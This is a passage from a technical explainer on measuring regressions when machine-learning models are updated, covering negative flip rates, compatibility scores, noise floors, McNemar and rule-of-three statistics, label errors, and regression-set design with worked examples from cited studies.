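The relative NFR also compares two failure rates. The new model fails on 3.33% of the inputs the old model got right and on 8% of all inputs, and 3.33 is 41.7% of 8. It fails on half of the inputs the old model got wrong, so the same inputs are mostly difficult for both models. The 96% model also has a relative NFR of 41.7%.

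The correction makes a visible difference in Yan and colleagues' ImageNet results.

| Replacement for ResNet-18 | New error | NFR | Relative NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.29% | 6.44% | 30.48% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.85% | 4.89% | 27.12% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.86% | 4.03% | 25.24% |

Compared with retraining the same network, moving to DenseNet-161 cuts the NFR by 37% but the relative NFR by only 17%. More than half of the apparent improvement in compatibility comes from DenseNet making fewer mistakes.

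Yan and colleagues observe that the relative NFR is always below 100% in their experiments, which they attribute to the models having trained on the same data. The formula allows higher values. For the very accurate model whose errors were all new, the relative NFR is 0.01/(0.90 × 0.01), or 111%.

Independence is also a lenient standard. Retraining a ResNet-18 with no attempt to preserve its decisions gives a relative NFR of about 30% (first row of the table), so a value of 42% is not very reassuring. Retraining the old model gives a more demanding comparison.

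When a team compares candidates to replace a particular old model, several of these measures are interchangeable. The relative NFR is the NFI divided by the old model's accuracy, which is the same for every candidate, so the two measures rank the candidates identically. The NFR, the share of old successes and BTC also agree with one another about which candidate is best. The NFI and the NFR can disagree, however. The 92% and 96% models, for example, tie on NFI, but one has twice the other's NFR. In such cases the NFR is the better guide to how much users will lose, and the relative NFR is the better guide to whether a training method is preserving old decisions or only reducing errors.

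Copying the old model gives a perfect score on every measure. The copy's NFR is zero, as Yan and colleagues point out, its BTC and BEC are 100%, and its NFI, relative NFR and churn are also zero. A more realistic case is a candidate with 10 negative flips and 40 positive ones. It scores far better than the 92% model on every compatibility measure, but it raises accuracy by only 0.3 points. Choosing between these two models requires deciding how many corrections are worth one new failure, which flip counts can't determine.

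### Outputs made of several parts

The four-cell table assumes that an output is either right or wrong. Many systems produce outputs with several parts, so evaluators must decide what to count. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues count flips both on whole outputs and on their parts.

Semantic parsing for a virtual assistant turns a spoken request into a tree of labelled spans, such as the intent (get directions) and the destination. Suppose a request has four spans. If the old model labels all four correctly and the new one gets three, there is one negative flip whether we count whole trees or spans. If the old model is right on spans 1, 2 and 3 and the new model is right on 1, 2 and 4, both trees are wrong, so the whole-tree count shows no flip, but the span count shows one negative flip and one positive flip.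 If span 3 is the destination, an assistant that found the right destination with the old model may no longer do so with the new one.

The other task was dependency parsing, in which the model links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. Replacing one parser with another of the same design, trained from a different random seed, gave an NFR of 3.67% for whole sentences and 1.55% for single words, which makes the regression look worse at the sentence level. NFI reverses the order, at 10.17% for sentences and 18.80% for words. This is because one wrong link makes the whole sentence count as wrong, so the error rate is about 36% for sentences and 8% for words, and flips make up a smaller share of the sentence errors. Switching to a parser with a different design raised both measures at both levels, even though whole-sentence accuracy improved by 1.95 points.

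In a system with several stages, flips can be counted at one stage or in the final answer. *RAGFlip* studies systems that retrieve passages and then answer a question from them. The old retriever was BM25, which matches keywords. A negative flip is a query for which BM25 found a relevant passage in its first ten results and the new retriever did not. On the HotpotQA question set, BM25 succeeded on 6,484 queries, and BGE, a neural retriever, failed on 143 of them (2.2%). The final answer changed from right to wrong for only 24 of those 143, or 0.37% of the 6,484.

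The low overall rate at which retrieval flips lead to wrong answers reflects a weak answering component more than resilience to missing passages. With BM25's passages, the component had already failed on 119 of the 143 questions. It had answered the other 24 correctly, and it got all 24 wrong after the flip. With two other retrievers, it lost 33 of 35 and 19 of 20 right answers. A better answering component would probably turn more of the same retrieval flips into wrong answers.

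### Numerical scores and rankings

When a model predicts a number, whether a change counts as a flip depends on how much error is allowed. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, counts a numerical prediction as correct if it is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the true value. If a model predicts house prices with a tolerance of £10,000, an update that increases the error on a house from £9,900 to £10,100 causes a negative flip, but one that increases it from £1,000 to £9,000 does not.

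If any drop in a continuous score counts as a flip, two equally good models will show negative flips on close to half the inputs. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to large language models, found many negative flips when it scored dialogue summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. It attributes them to the sensitivity of continuous scores to small changes. A count of this kind needs to either exclude drops too small for someone to notice or be reported with the average size of the drop.

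Hospitals often use a model's scores only to put patients in order of risk, with no fixed line at all. For this use, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, count pairs of patients in place of single patients. Each pair contains one patient who had the outcome, such as death in hospital, and one who did not. A model ranks the pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk. The share of pairs that a model ranks correctly is its AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model separates the two groups. Rank-based compatibility is then

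$$C^R = \frac{\text{pairs both models rank correctly}}{\text{pairs the old model ranks correctly}},$$

which is BTC with pairs as the unit.

Their worked example has 11 patients, who form 30 pairs. The old model is right on 9 patients and 26 pairs, and the new one on 10 patients and 28 pairs. The new model keeps 8 of the 9 correct labels, so BTC is 8/9, or 89%. It keeps 25 of the 26 correct rankings, so $C^R$ is 25/26, or 96%. One pair flips negatively and three flip positively.

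The limits on the NFR carry over as well. When the new model's AUROC is at least as high as the old one's, and both are above 0.5,

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{new}} - 1}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{old}}} \;\le\; C^R \;\le\; 1.$$

A high compatibility score is less impressive when the lowest possible score is also high. For the eleven patients, the lower limit is 24/26, or 92%, so the score of 96% is only halfway up the possible range. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 91.1% for BTC in the 10,000-input example.

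Ötles and colleagues object to BTC mainly because it depends on each model's decision threshold. In their example, two models both rank every pair of patients correctly. $C^R$ is always 100%, but BTC is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the threshold chosen for the new model. This makes a result from Bansal and colleagues harder to interpret. They trained logistic regression classifiers to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 40%. Because the compatibility score depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't, these figures can't show how much of the loss of compatibility came from reordering patients and how much from the choice of threshold.

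Because $C^R$ ignores the threshold, it can miss changes in which patients set off an alarm. If a new model halves every risk estimate, the order of patients stays the same and $C^R$ is 100%. But if a ward's alarm still goes off at the old threshold of 0.5, a patient whose estimated risk falls from 0.8 to 0.4 no longer sets it off. Counting pairs can also hide how bad one failure is. If the new model ranks one patient who dies below 200 survivors whom the old model ranked below her, that counts as 200 flipped pairs, the same as if 200 patients who die each fell below one survivor.

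### Classes, neighbourhoods and explanations

Every measure so far gives all inputs of a test set the same weight. *A Generalized Backward Compatibility Metric* (Sakai, 2022) broadens the compatibility score with metrics that, according to Suzuki, measure compatibility in terms of true positives (cases of the class of interest that a model catches) and false negatives (cases it misses). To see why this might matter, suppose 500 of the 10,000 inputs are fraudulent payments. The old model catches 400 of them. The new one catches 420 but misses 60 of the original 400, so it keeps 85% of the frauds the old model caught. This is well below the overall BTC of 96.7%, because the many honest payments dominate the average.

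*A Robust Backward Compatibility Metric for Model Retraining* (Matsuno and Sakuma, 2023) proposes a metric that, again by Suzuki's account, considers the local distribution of the data. This is appealing partly because an old model may get one input right by luck while failing on most similar inputs. A plain count treats losing that answer the same as losing one in a region where the old model was reliable.

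An updated model can also make the same decisions for different reasons. Matsuno (2024), in *Backward Compatibility in Attributive Explanation and Enhanced Model Training Method*, measures the average agreement between the old and new models' feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to the prediction. Suzuki does something similar for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. His simplest measure counts the features that appear in one tree's explanation but not in the other's, and divides by the total number of features. By default, he averages this over the inputs that the old model got right. For example, if a bank's model uses ten features, the old tree might refuse an applicant because of low income and high debt, and the new one because of low income and short employment. Debt and employment each appear in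 only one explanation, so the change is 2/10, or 0.2. Flip measures would miss this change because both trees refuse the applicant, but it would matter to someone who had just paid off her debts on the bank's advice.

### Which figures to report together

A report should give at least the size of the test set, both models' accuracies and the number of negative flips. In the example, these are 10,000 inputs, accuracies of 90% and 92%, and 300 negative flips. A reader can use them to fill in all four cells and calculate every measure in the table at the start of this section except churn, which also requires the number of wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer. If the report gives NFR as a percentage, it should state the denominator. It should also include a confidence interval for the count and the flip rate of a plain retraining run, since some flips occur by chance.

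Which other figures to report depends on who or what relies on the model. If people have learned when to trust it, BTC fits best, preferably calculated on the kinds of input where they do trust it. If programs process its output, it makes sense to follow Srivastava and colleagues' advice to report BTC and BEC together, and to add churn so that wrong answers that change to different wrong answers are also counted. Comparisons between updates that start from different old models or use different datasets should include the relative NFR or NFI alongside the NFR.

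For structured outputs, the whole-output and part-level counts can give opposite results, so a release decision needs both. If the model is one stage of a larger system, the decision also needs a count at the final output. For risk scores that order patients, $C^R$ is most informative when reported with its lower limit, and any threshold that triggers an action needs its own BTC, calculated with the thresholds the hospital will use.

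## Telling real flips from noise

Some of the 300 negative flips in the 10,000-input example may come from the changes the developers made, and some would have occurred after any retraining. Others may not be real failures, because the test label is wrong or because both models' predictions were little better than guesses. Flips due to chance in training still matter to users, since a deployed classifier repeats the same mistake whenever it receives the same input. But a team that blames them on its new architecture will try to fix the architecture instead of addressing the variation between training runs.

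### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the rate of negative flips caused by training randomness alone. To measure it, a team retrains the old model with the same architecture, data and settings but a new random seed, then counts the negative flips between the model in service and the retrained one. Batch order and hardware effects should vary as they would in any training run, because fixing them would make the floor too low for a fair comparison with the candidate model.

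One of the BERT updates that Xie and colleagues tested changed only the random seed. The table gives the NFR in percent on four tasks: judging grammar (CoLA), matching sentences (MRPC), matching questions (QQP), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

| Replacement for BERT | CoLA | MRPC | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, new seed | 3.36 | 4.17 | 2.32 | 3.56 |
| Larger BERT | 3.16 | 5.88 | 2.82 | 3.95 |
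| RoBERTa | 4.67 | 4.66 | 1.98 | 2.64 |
| ELECTRA | 5.18 | 5.39 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| ALBERT | 10.74 | 6.86 | 3.78 | 5.22 |

Moving to a larger BERT gave a negative flip rate of 3.16% on CoLA, but changing only the seed gave 3.36% (first row), so the 3.16% can't be attributed to the larger model. ALBERT's rate is well above the seed-only rate on every task.

An NFR below the floor may only reflect higher accuracy. On MNLI, RoBERTa had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 16.5% for the reseeded BERT. The relative NFR, which corrects for this difference, is about 25% for RoBERTa and 26% for BERT, so RoBERTa's advantage nearly disappears. When accuracies differ, it makes sense to compare both the NFR and the relative NFR with the floor.

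One retrained model isn't enough to estimate the noise floor on a small test set. CoLA has about 1,000 test sentences, and elsewhere in the same paper the flip rates are 4.41% for the new seed and 2.68% for the larger BERT. That new-seed rate, which is the noise floor, differs from the earlier figure by a full point. Large test sets give steadier figures. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, the 15.22% churn between ImageNet runs had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points.

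Few teams can afford to retrain a large language model just to measure the noise floor, but they can run the old model twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, did this with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. Repeating the same command flipped 1.31% of the scores between right and wrong. Switching from eight GPUs to one, to another type of GPU or to other serving software flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. These figures count flips in both directions and accuracy barely changed, so the NFR was about half as large, roughly 0.6% to 1.3%. Retraining would probably give a higher floor, because rerunning the same model doesn't include the randomness of training.

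### An interval on the rate

The next step is to put an interval on the candidate's own NFR. If $N$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of test inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

$$N \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{N(1-N)}{n}} = 0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{10{,}000}},$$

or about 2.7% to 3.3%. The formula assumes independent inputs. Ten photographs of the same fox carry less information than photographs of ten foxes, so a test set with many near-duplicates needs a wider interval.

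The approximation is poor when there are only a few flips. Wilson's interval works better, and most statistical software offers it. For 17 flips in 400 sentence pairs, about the size of the MRPC result, it runs from 2.7% to 6.7%, a range that includes the 5.88% for the larger BERT.

This interval covers uncertainty about the test inputs, not about training. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two. Data noise comes from having drawn one set of questions when another would have served as well. Prediction noise comes from variation in the answers to a fixed question, whether from random sampling or from a different training seed. The variances add:

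$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}.$$

A team needs several retrained models and enough test inputs to make a claim about its training method, and not just about one candidate. Retraining a model many times and testing it on the same questions measures only prediction noise, while an interval for two fixed classifiers doesn't account for the models that other seeds would have produced.

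### What McNemar's test can show

Many evaluations report McNemar's test, which the statistician McNemar introduced in 1947 for comparing two proportions measured on the same cases. It uses only the flips. With $b$ negative flips and $c$ positive flips, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(300-500)^2}{800} = 50.$$

If the models were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 50 is therefore overwhelming evidence that accuracy has changed, in this case for the better.

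With few flips, one can calculate the probability exactly by treating each flip as a toss of a fair coin. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. Nine tosses would split at least this unevenly with a probability of 0.039. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake consider such exact tests overly conservative and recommend the mid-$p$ version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.021 here.

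Testing both models on the same inputs makes the comparison more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two models' scores as independent would overstate the uncertainty of the accuracy difference by a factor of about 2.2 when both models have accuracy near 50% and their scores differ on 10% of questions.

McNemar's test compares the numbers of negative and positive flips, so it can't show that there were no flips. If an update caused 3,000 of each, the test statistic would be zero. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a small example in which Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It correctly rejected nine the first time and eight the second. Only 11 verdicts stayed the same, because it lost four correct rejections and gained three, yet the test gave a $p$-value of 1.

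Kübler and colleagues want the test to focus on accuracy. Among their lower-precision versions of Llama, one that calculated with 8-bit numbers flipped 8.71% of scores with no loss of accuracy. Another, which used 8-bit numbers only for attention and the stored record of earlier text, flipped 9.03% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy. That loss was significant under their one-sided version of McNemar's test ($p = 0.00002$). The flip rates are almost the same, so they don't show which version got worse. Kübler and colleagues add that flips have no principled null hypothesis, because they occur even when a change to the system should be harmless.

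That is a good argument against using flips to detect lost accuracy, but flips can still be informative about compatibility. By the identity for accuracy changes, the version with no accuracy loss had about 1,100 negative flips, while a plain rerun had about 160. Someone who relied on the old answers would notice the difference. The measured noise floor can also serve as the missing null hypothesis.

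To test whether a candidate exceeds the floor, a team can apply McNemar's method to the flips. Suppose the candidate fails on 300 inputs that the old model got right, a retrained copy of the old model fails on 220, and 90 inputs are in both groups. The candidate alone fails on 210 and the copy alone fails on 130, so the statistic is $(210-130)^2/340 = 18.8$, well above 3.84. This shows that the candidate causes more negative flips than that particular copy. The team should repeat the comparison with other copies in case the first was unusually close to the old model.

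### When no flips turn up

A regression set may show no flips at all, especially if it is small. The simple interval above then shrinks to exactly zero, which is plainly too confident. Instead, one can look for the largest flip rate $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent cases:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

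This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact form. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the approximation for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no events doesn't prove that a treatment can't cause them.

Testing 300 cases without a flip rules out only flip rates above about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no flips, or about 4,700 with one. The cases must also be a random sample of the inputs that the claim covers. A hand-picked regression set can show that certain important cases still work, but it can't bound the flip rate on live traffic.

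*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. In a test set, a subgroup might be a single class. If that class has 60 images and none of them flips, its true flip rate could still be nearly 5%.

A limit of 0.1% may be unachievable for ordinary inputs. Even the lowest rate in the range for rerunning Llama, 0.6%, would produce about 18 negative flips in 3,000 questions. The limit is more realistic for inputs that the old model handles with a wide margin.

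### Wrong labels

Every count so far assumes that the test labels are correct. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example of a wrong label from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The question asks for a biotic factor (one that involves living things) that could affect the growth of a population. The answer key lists "destruction of the ozone layer", but the right answer is a sudden reduction in animal food. If the old model chose the ozone layer and the new one chooses food, the evaluation records a negative flip even though the new model has corrected a mistake.

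Wrong labels are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten well-known datasets. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers judged each flagged example that was checked. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, nearly 6%. Experts who also reviewed images the program had not flagged put the figure closer to 20%, and many of the additional errors were on images that show more than one class. On a set of this size, the 4.89% NFR for replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 would be about 2,400 images, so wrong labels could account for a noticeable share of those flips.

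Label errors can also hide real regressions. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers could correct. By the original labels, ResNet-18 came last and NASNet, a much larger network, came first. By the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first and NASNet 29th. On these images, replacing ResNet-18 with NASNet would therefore produce negative flips that look positive under the original labels. Correcting the labels left the ranking over the whole validation set essentially unchanged, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this.

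In language benchmarks, the share of faulty questions varies greatly by subject. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, but it found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. It also suggests that models which give the official answer to a faulty question may have memorised it during training. If an updated model no longer gave a memorised wrong answer, the change would look like a regression.

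Checking the labels of flipped inputs is an efficient way to find labelling errors, because bad labels tend to turn up where capable models' answers differ from the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve language models on medical questions, reports 94 questions on which no model's answer matched the key but at least eight models gave the same other answer. Another language model audited the answer keys and upheld a complaint about 59 of these questions. Because the auditor was itself a language model, clinicians still need to review these complaints.

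Correcting labels can bias the count of flips if reviewers check only some kinds of answers. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system answered confidently and got wrong. According to its documentation, this leaves the overall error rate unknown. Likewise, a team that reviews only negative flips will remove false ones from the count but miss real ones hidden by wrong labels. Reviewers should also check positive flips and a random sample of unchanged inputs, without knowing which model gave which answer. Teams can start with the questions from fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised to remove errors and ambiguity in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*

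### Flips from guessing

Some questions have a defensible answer but give a model nothing to reason from. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* cites one that asks what Kramer's self-referential book might be about. The answer is a coffee table, which only someone who remembers the episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* would know.

If two models guess independently among four options, each is right with probability 1/4. By the $p(1-p)$ formula for independent runs, the expected NFR is

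$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{4} = 18.75\%.$$

Two models that guess independently on four-option questions will have an average negative flip rate (NFR) of 18.75%. Positive flips are equally common, so accuracy stays around 25% and McNemar's test should show no significant difference. With ten options, the NFR is 9%. Even if both models know the same 80% of the answers and guess only the rest among four options, the NFR will average 3.75%. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order helps to expose guesses, because a model that knows the answer should keep choosing it.

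### Models that sample their answers

A language model can also change its answer without any update. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. At temperature zero it always chooses the most probable token (greedy decoding). At higher temperatures its answer to the same question can vary between runs, so it answers correctly with some probability $p$.

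Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. Wang gives the example of two models with near 50% accuracy on the HumanEval programming problems. The difference between their scores must be about 11 points to be significant if the scores are treated as unrelated, 8 points if they are paired by problem, and between 2 and 4 points if they are paired and averaged over several answers.

Repeated answers can also show which questions are unstable. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Of its 12,032 questions, 5,604 got the same score every time. They propose dropping these when testing for lost accuracy, because the remaining questions contained 2,116 of the 2,472 flips in a 4-bit version of the model. Dropping these questions may be a mistake when tracking regressions. The other 356 flips were on questions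 where the old model had been consistent, so they are the least likely to be noise.

### A reliable-change test for single questions

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tries to determine whether an update made a real difference on each question. The method comes from clinical psychology, where the Reliable Change Index divides a patient's change in score by the change that measurement error would typically produce. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable.

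The study used 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all models of seven or eight billion weights. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7. If $p_i$ is the share of right answers to question $i$, the index is

$$\text{RCI}_i = \frac{p_{i,\text{new}} - p_{i,\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}.$$

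The standard error of measurement is $\text{SEM} = \text{SD}(p)\sqrt{1-r}$, where $\text{SD}(p)$ is the spread of $p$ across questions and $r$ measures how well the two halves of a model's answers agree. For the Llama pair, $S_{\text{diff}}$ was 0.085. A question that went from seven right answers in ten to five has an index of $-0.2/0.085 = -2.4$, so it counts as a reliable deterioration.

By this measure, 78.7% of the questions showed no reliable change for Llama, while 11.0% improved and 10.3% worsened. For Qwen, 72.0% showed no reliable change, 15.3% improved and 12.7% worsened. Average accuracy still rose, by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen.

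Cacioli also compared the results with single greedy answers from the Llama models. Greedy scoring flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index had marked as reliably changed. The paper concludes that greedy evaluation missed 42% of reliable changes and "falsely flags 25% of unchanged items". The second figure has the wrong denominator. The 83 questions are 25% of those that greedy scoring flagged, but only about 5% of the roughly 1,570 with no reliable change on the index.

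Whether a flip in the greedy answer is a false alarm depends on how people will use the model. If a service uses greedy decoding, the flip changes the answer its users receive, even if the probabilities at temperature 0.7 hardly moved.

A more serious problem is the size of $S_{\text{diff}}$. It is one number for all questions, and many questions were always right or always wrong, with almost no variation from sampling. They pull the estimate down for everything else. For a question with $p = 0.5$ in both versions, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is

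$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} \approx 0.22,$$

more than twice the pooled figure. A difference of two answers in ten passes the study's threshold, and such a question would show a difference at least that large about half the time with no change in the model. Cacioli acknowledges the single error term but considers it conservative, because a check with separate errors by difficulty found even more reliable change. That can't be right for questions near $p = 0.5$, where ten independent answers can't be that precise.

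The paper reports that 86% of Qwen questions changed reliably, after excluding those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. This exclusion removes only questions with no change, so it makes changes look even more common. The figure for the full set, 28%, is the better summary.

The study's check against chance doesn't settle the matter either. The study shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and reported upper limits of 229 questions for Llama and 299 for Qwen in each direction. Tossing a coin for the direction of change on each of the 426 Llama and 560 Qwen questions marked as reliably changed would give almost exactly the same limits. The check therefore seems to test whether one direction dominates, not whether the changes exceed sampling noise. Cacioli reports that Qwen's 254 deteriorations fell below the limit. That doesn't prove they were noise, but the check provides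 no evidence that they were real.

For Llama, the paper reports that 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded the limit of 229. Those add up to 591, not 426. The percentages for the full set imply counts of 220 and 206, which do add up to 426, but neither exceeds the limit.

These objections do not explain the large changes. On half of Qwen's 560 marked questions, the share of correct answers changed by at least 90 percentage points, which sampling would almost never produce. The paper also reports a change of at least 40 points on 84.3% of the 560, or about 472 questions. Only 306 questions improved, so at least 166 got worse by 40 points or more. Even if both versions had answered all 652 questions left after the exclusions by coin toss, chance would explain fewer than 40 drops that large. Qwen's update therefore caused many real losses, though the exact number is uncertain.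 The evidence for Llama is weaker because its changes were smaller and its counts conflict.

Cacioli recommends at least three samples per question because $r$ reaches 0.90 with three. But $r$ mostly reflects how well the scores separate easy questions from hard ones. With three answers per version, only a swing between none right and all three right would be convincing for a question near $p = 0.5$. It is safer to use a first round of answers to find suspicious questions, then ask both models those questions again and judge the change only on the new answers. Most questions that stood out by luck in the first round will not stand out in the second.

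## Finding where flips fall and what they cost

The 300 negative flips in the 10,000-input example could be scattered across every kind of input, or they could include most cases of one rare disease. The NFR would be 3% either way. A team needs a regression set with enough cases of each important kind to tell these situations apart, and an estimate of how much harm each failure would do.

### Building a regression set

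A random sample of recent production inputs shows how often users will meet a flip, but it contains few rare cases. If one patient in a thousand has a certain disease, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and losing three would barely move the NFR. The team therefore has to collect rare and dangerous cases separately. If it wants a single rate for live traffic, it should weight the flip rate $N_s$ of each slice by that slice's share of traffic, $w_s$:

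$$\text{NFR} = \sum_s w_s N_s.$$

Suppose the set has 1,000 ordinary cases with 20 flips and 1,000 rare cases with 100 flips, and rare cases make up 1% of traffic. Pooling them gives an NFR of 6%, but the rate users experience will be 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 2.1%. The report should still list the 10% rate for rare cases separately.

Past failures first need to be sorted by whether the old model now gets them right. If the team has since fixed a failure, the new model could lose the fix. An input that the old model still gets wrong can only flip positively, so including it helps measure progress but dilutes the NFR.

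Unstable inputs are also good candidates. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, found that networks repeatedly "forget" some examples during training, getting them right and later wrong, but never forget others. Different architectures tend to forget the same ones. In Srivastava and colleagues' retrained credit models, examples that flipped negatively had about 1.8 forgetting events on average, compared with 0.6 for those both models got right and 0.9 for those both got wrong. As they compared more pairs of retrained models, the number of test cases that had ever flipped rose steeply over the first five pairs, then levelled off at about 800 of 1,973. A few retraining runs may therefore find many of the vulnerable inputs, at least for a model this simple. A set chosen for instability will have a higher flip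 rate than ordinary traffic, so the team should report it separately.

The team must also keep the regression set out of the new model's training data. Otherwise, the new model may avoid a flip only because it memorised the answer.

### Testing one ability at a time

Flip rates vary widely between tasks even when the update is the same. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, the NFR was 1.22% for judging whether film reviews were positive and 13.1% on RTE, a set of about 300 sentence pairs where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. RoBERTa made many more errors on RTE than on the reviews, but the relative NFR, which adjusts for this, was still higher on RTE, at about 53% compared with 22%.

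Behavioural tests look for flips in particular abilities. Each test changes one feature of an input, with a known effect on the right answer. Xie and colleagues used CheckList, a method for generating such tests from templates, to examine models that judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. They replaced BERT with a larger BERT and ran ten tests of 500 sentence pairs each. The table shows the results for six of the tests, in percent.

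| Change | Example | Paraphrase? | Old error | NFR, one seed | NFR, mean of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | more courageous / more brave | yes | 0.0 | 42.3 | 77.0 |
| Active to passive | Jeremy missed the game / The game was missed by Jeremy | yes | 0.1 | 9.3 | 58.0 |
| Active to passive, two people | Christian remembers Alyssa / Alyssa is remembered by Christian | yes | 0.1 | 90.0 | 95.5 |
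| People swapped | Shannon is proposing to Samantha / Samantha is proposing to Shannon | no | 0.0 | 47.1 | 70.7 |
| "He" and "she" swapped | he would reject her / she would reject him | no | 0.0 | 13.4 | 12.3 |
| "Before" to "after" | before / after becoming an architect | no | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the two ordinary paraphrase test sets, the same change of model gave NFRs of only 2.82% and 5.88%. Those averages hid the fact that the new model had almost completely lost the ability to match active and passive sentences about two people.

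The last row is zero only because the old model had failed every case, so the update had no correct answers to break. Another test swaps "more" for "less", and again the old model's error rate was 100%. But template labels need checking as much as any others. The paper's example labels "I can become more passive" and "I can become less passive" as paraphrases, which they are not. If the whole test used that label, the old model was right every time.

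Xie and colleagues also noticed that a model tends to pass or fail nearly all 500 cases of a test together. For a test that added a modifier such as "truly", the NFR averaged 59.5% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. Because the 500 cases are far from independent, several differently worded templates would be more informative than hundreds of sentences from one.

### Noisy training data

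New training data can concentrate flips in one part of the input space. Srivastava and colleagues studied this by training a model on a small, clean dataset, then continuing training from its weights on a larger dataset with deliberate errors. In one experiment, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images and switched some of the car and truck labels. With 30% noise, accuracy rose overall and for both affected classes, but BEC fell noticeably, meaning that a larger share of the remaining errors was new. Above 40% noise, accuracy on the two classes began to fall while overall accuracy still rose.

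The damage can also spread to other classes. In a test with handwritten digits, researchers removed the class 0 and added images of zeros labelled as 6. Negative flips increased for 2, 5 and 9 as well as for 6.

Checking accuracy class by class can miss a regression that cuts across classes. Srivastava and colleagues imagined a team that scrapes film reviews from websites and uses the star ratings as labels, until a comedy site changes its layout and the scraper starts attaching the wrong ratings. To simulate this, they expanded a training set from 400 to 1,600 reviews and reversed some labels on reviews containing the word "comedy". At noise levels between 40% and 47%, accuracy improved on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, up from 20% without noise. These percentages are based on few flips, because the test set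 had only 400 reviews, but a threefold increase would stand out to anyone who read the flipped cases, so it is worth reading them before deciding which slices to check.

### Compression and rare cases

Compression can also cause uneven losses while average accuracy barely changes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied quantization and pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed differently from overall accuracy. They also counted the images whose most common predicted label differed between the compressed and uncompressed networks.

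| Version | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images with a different most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
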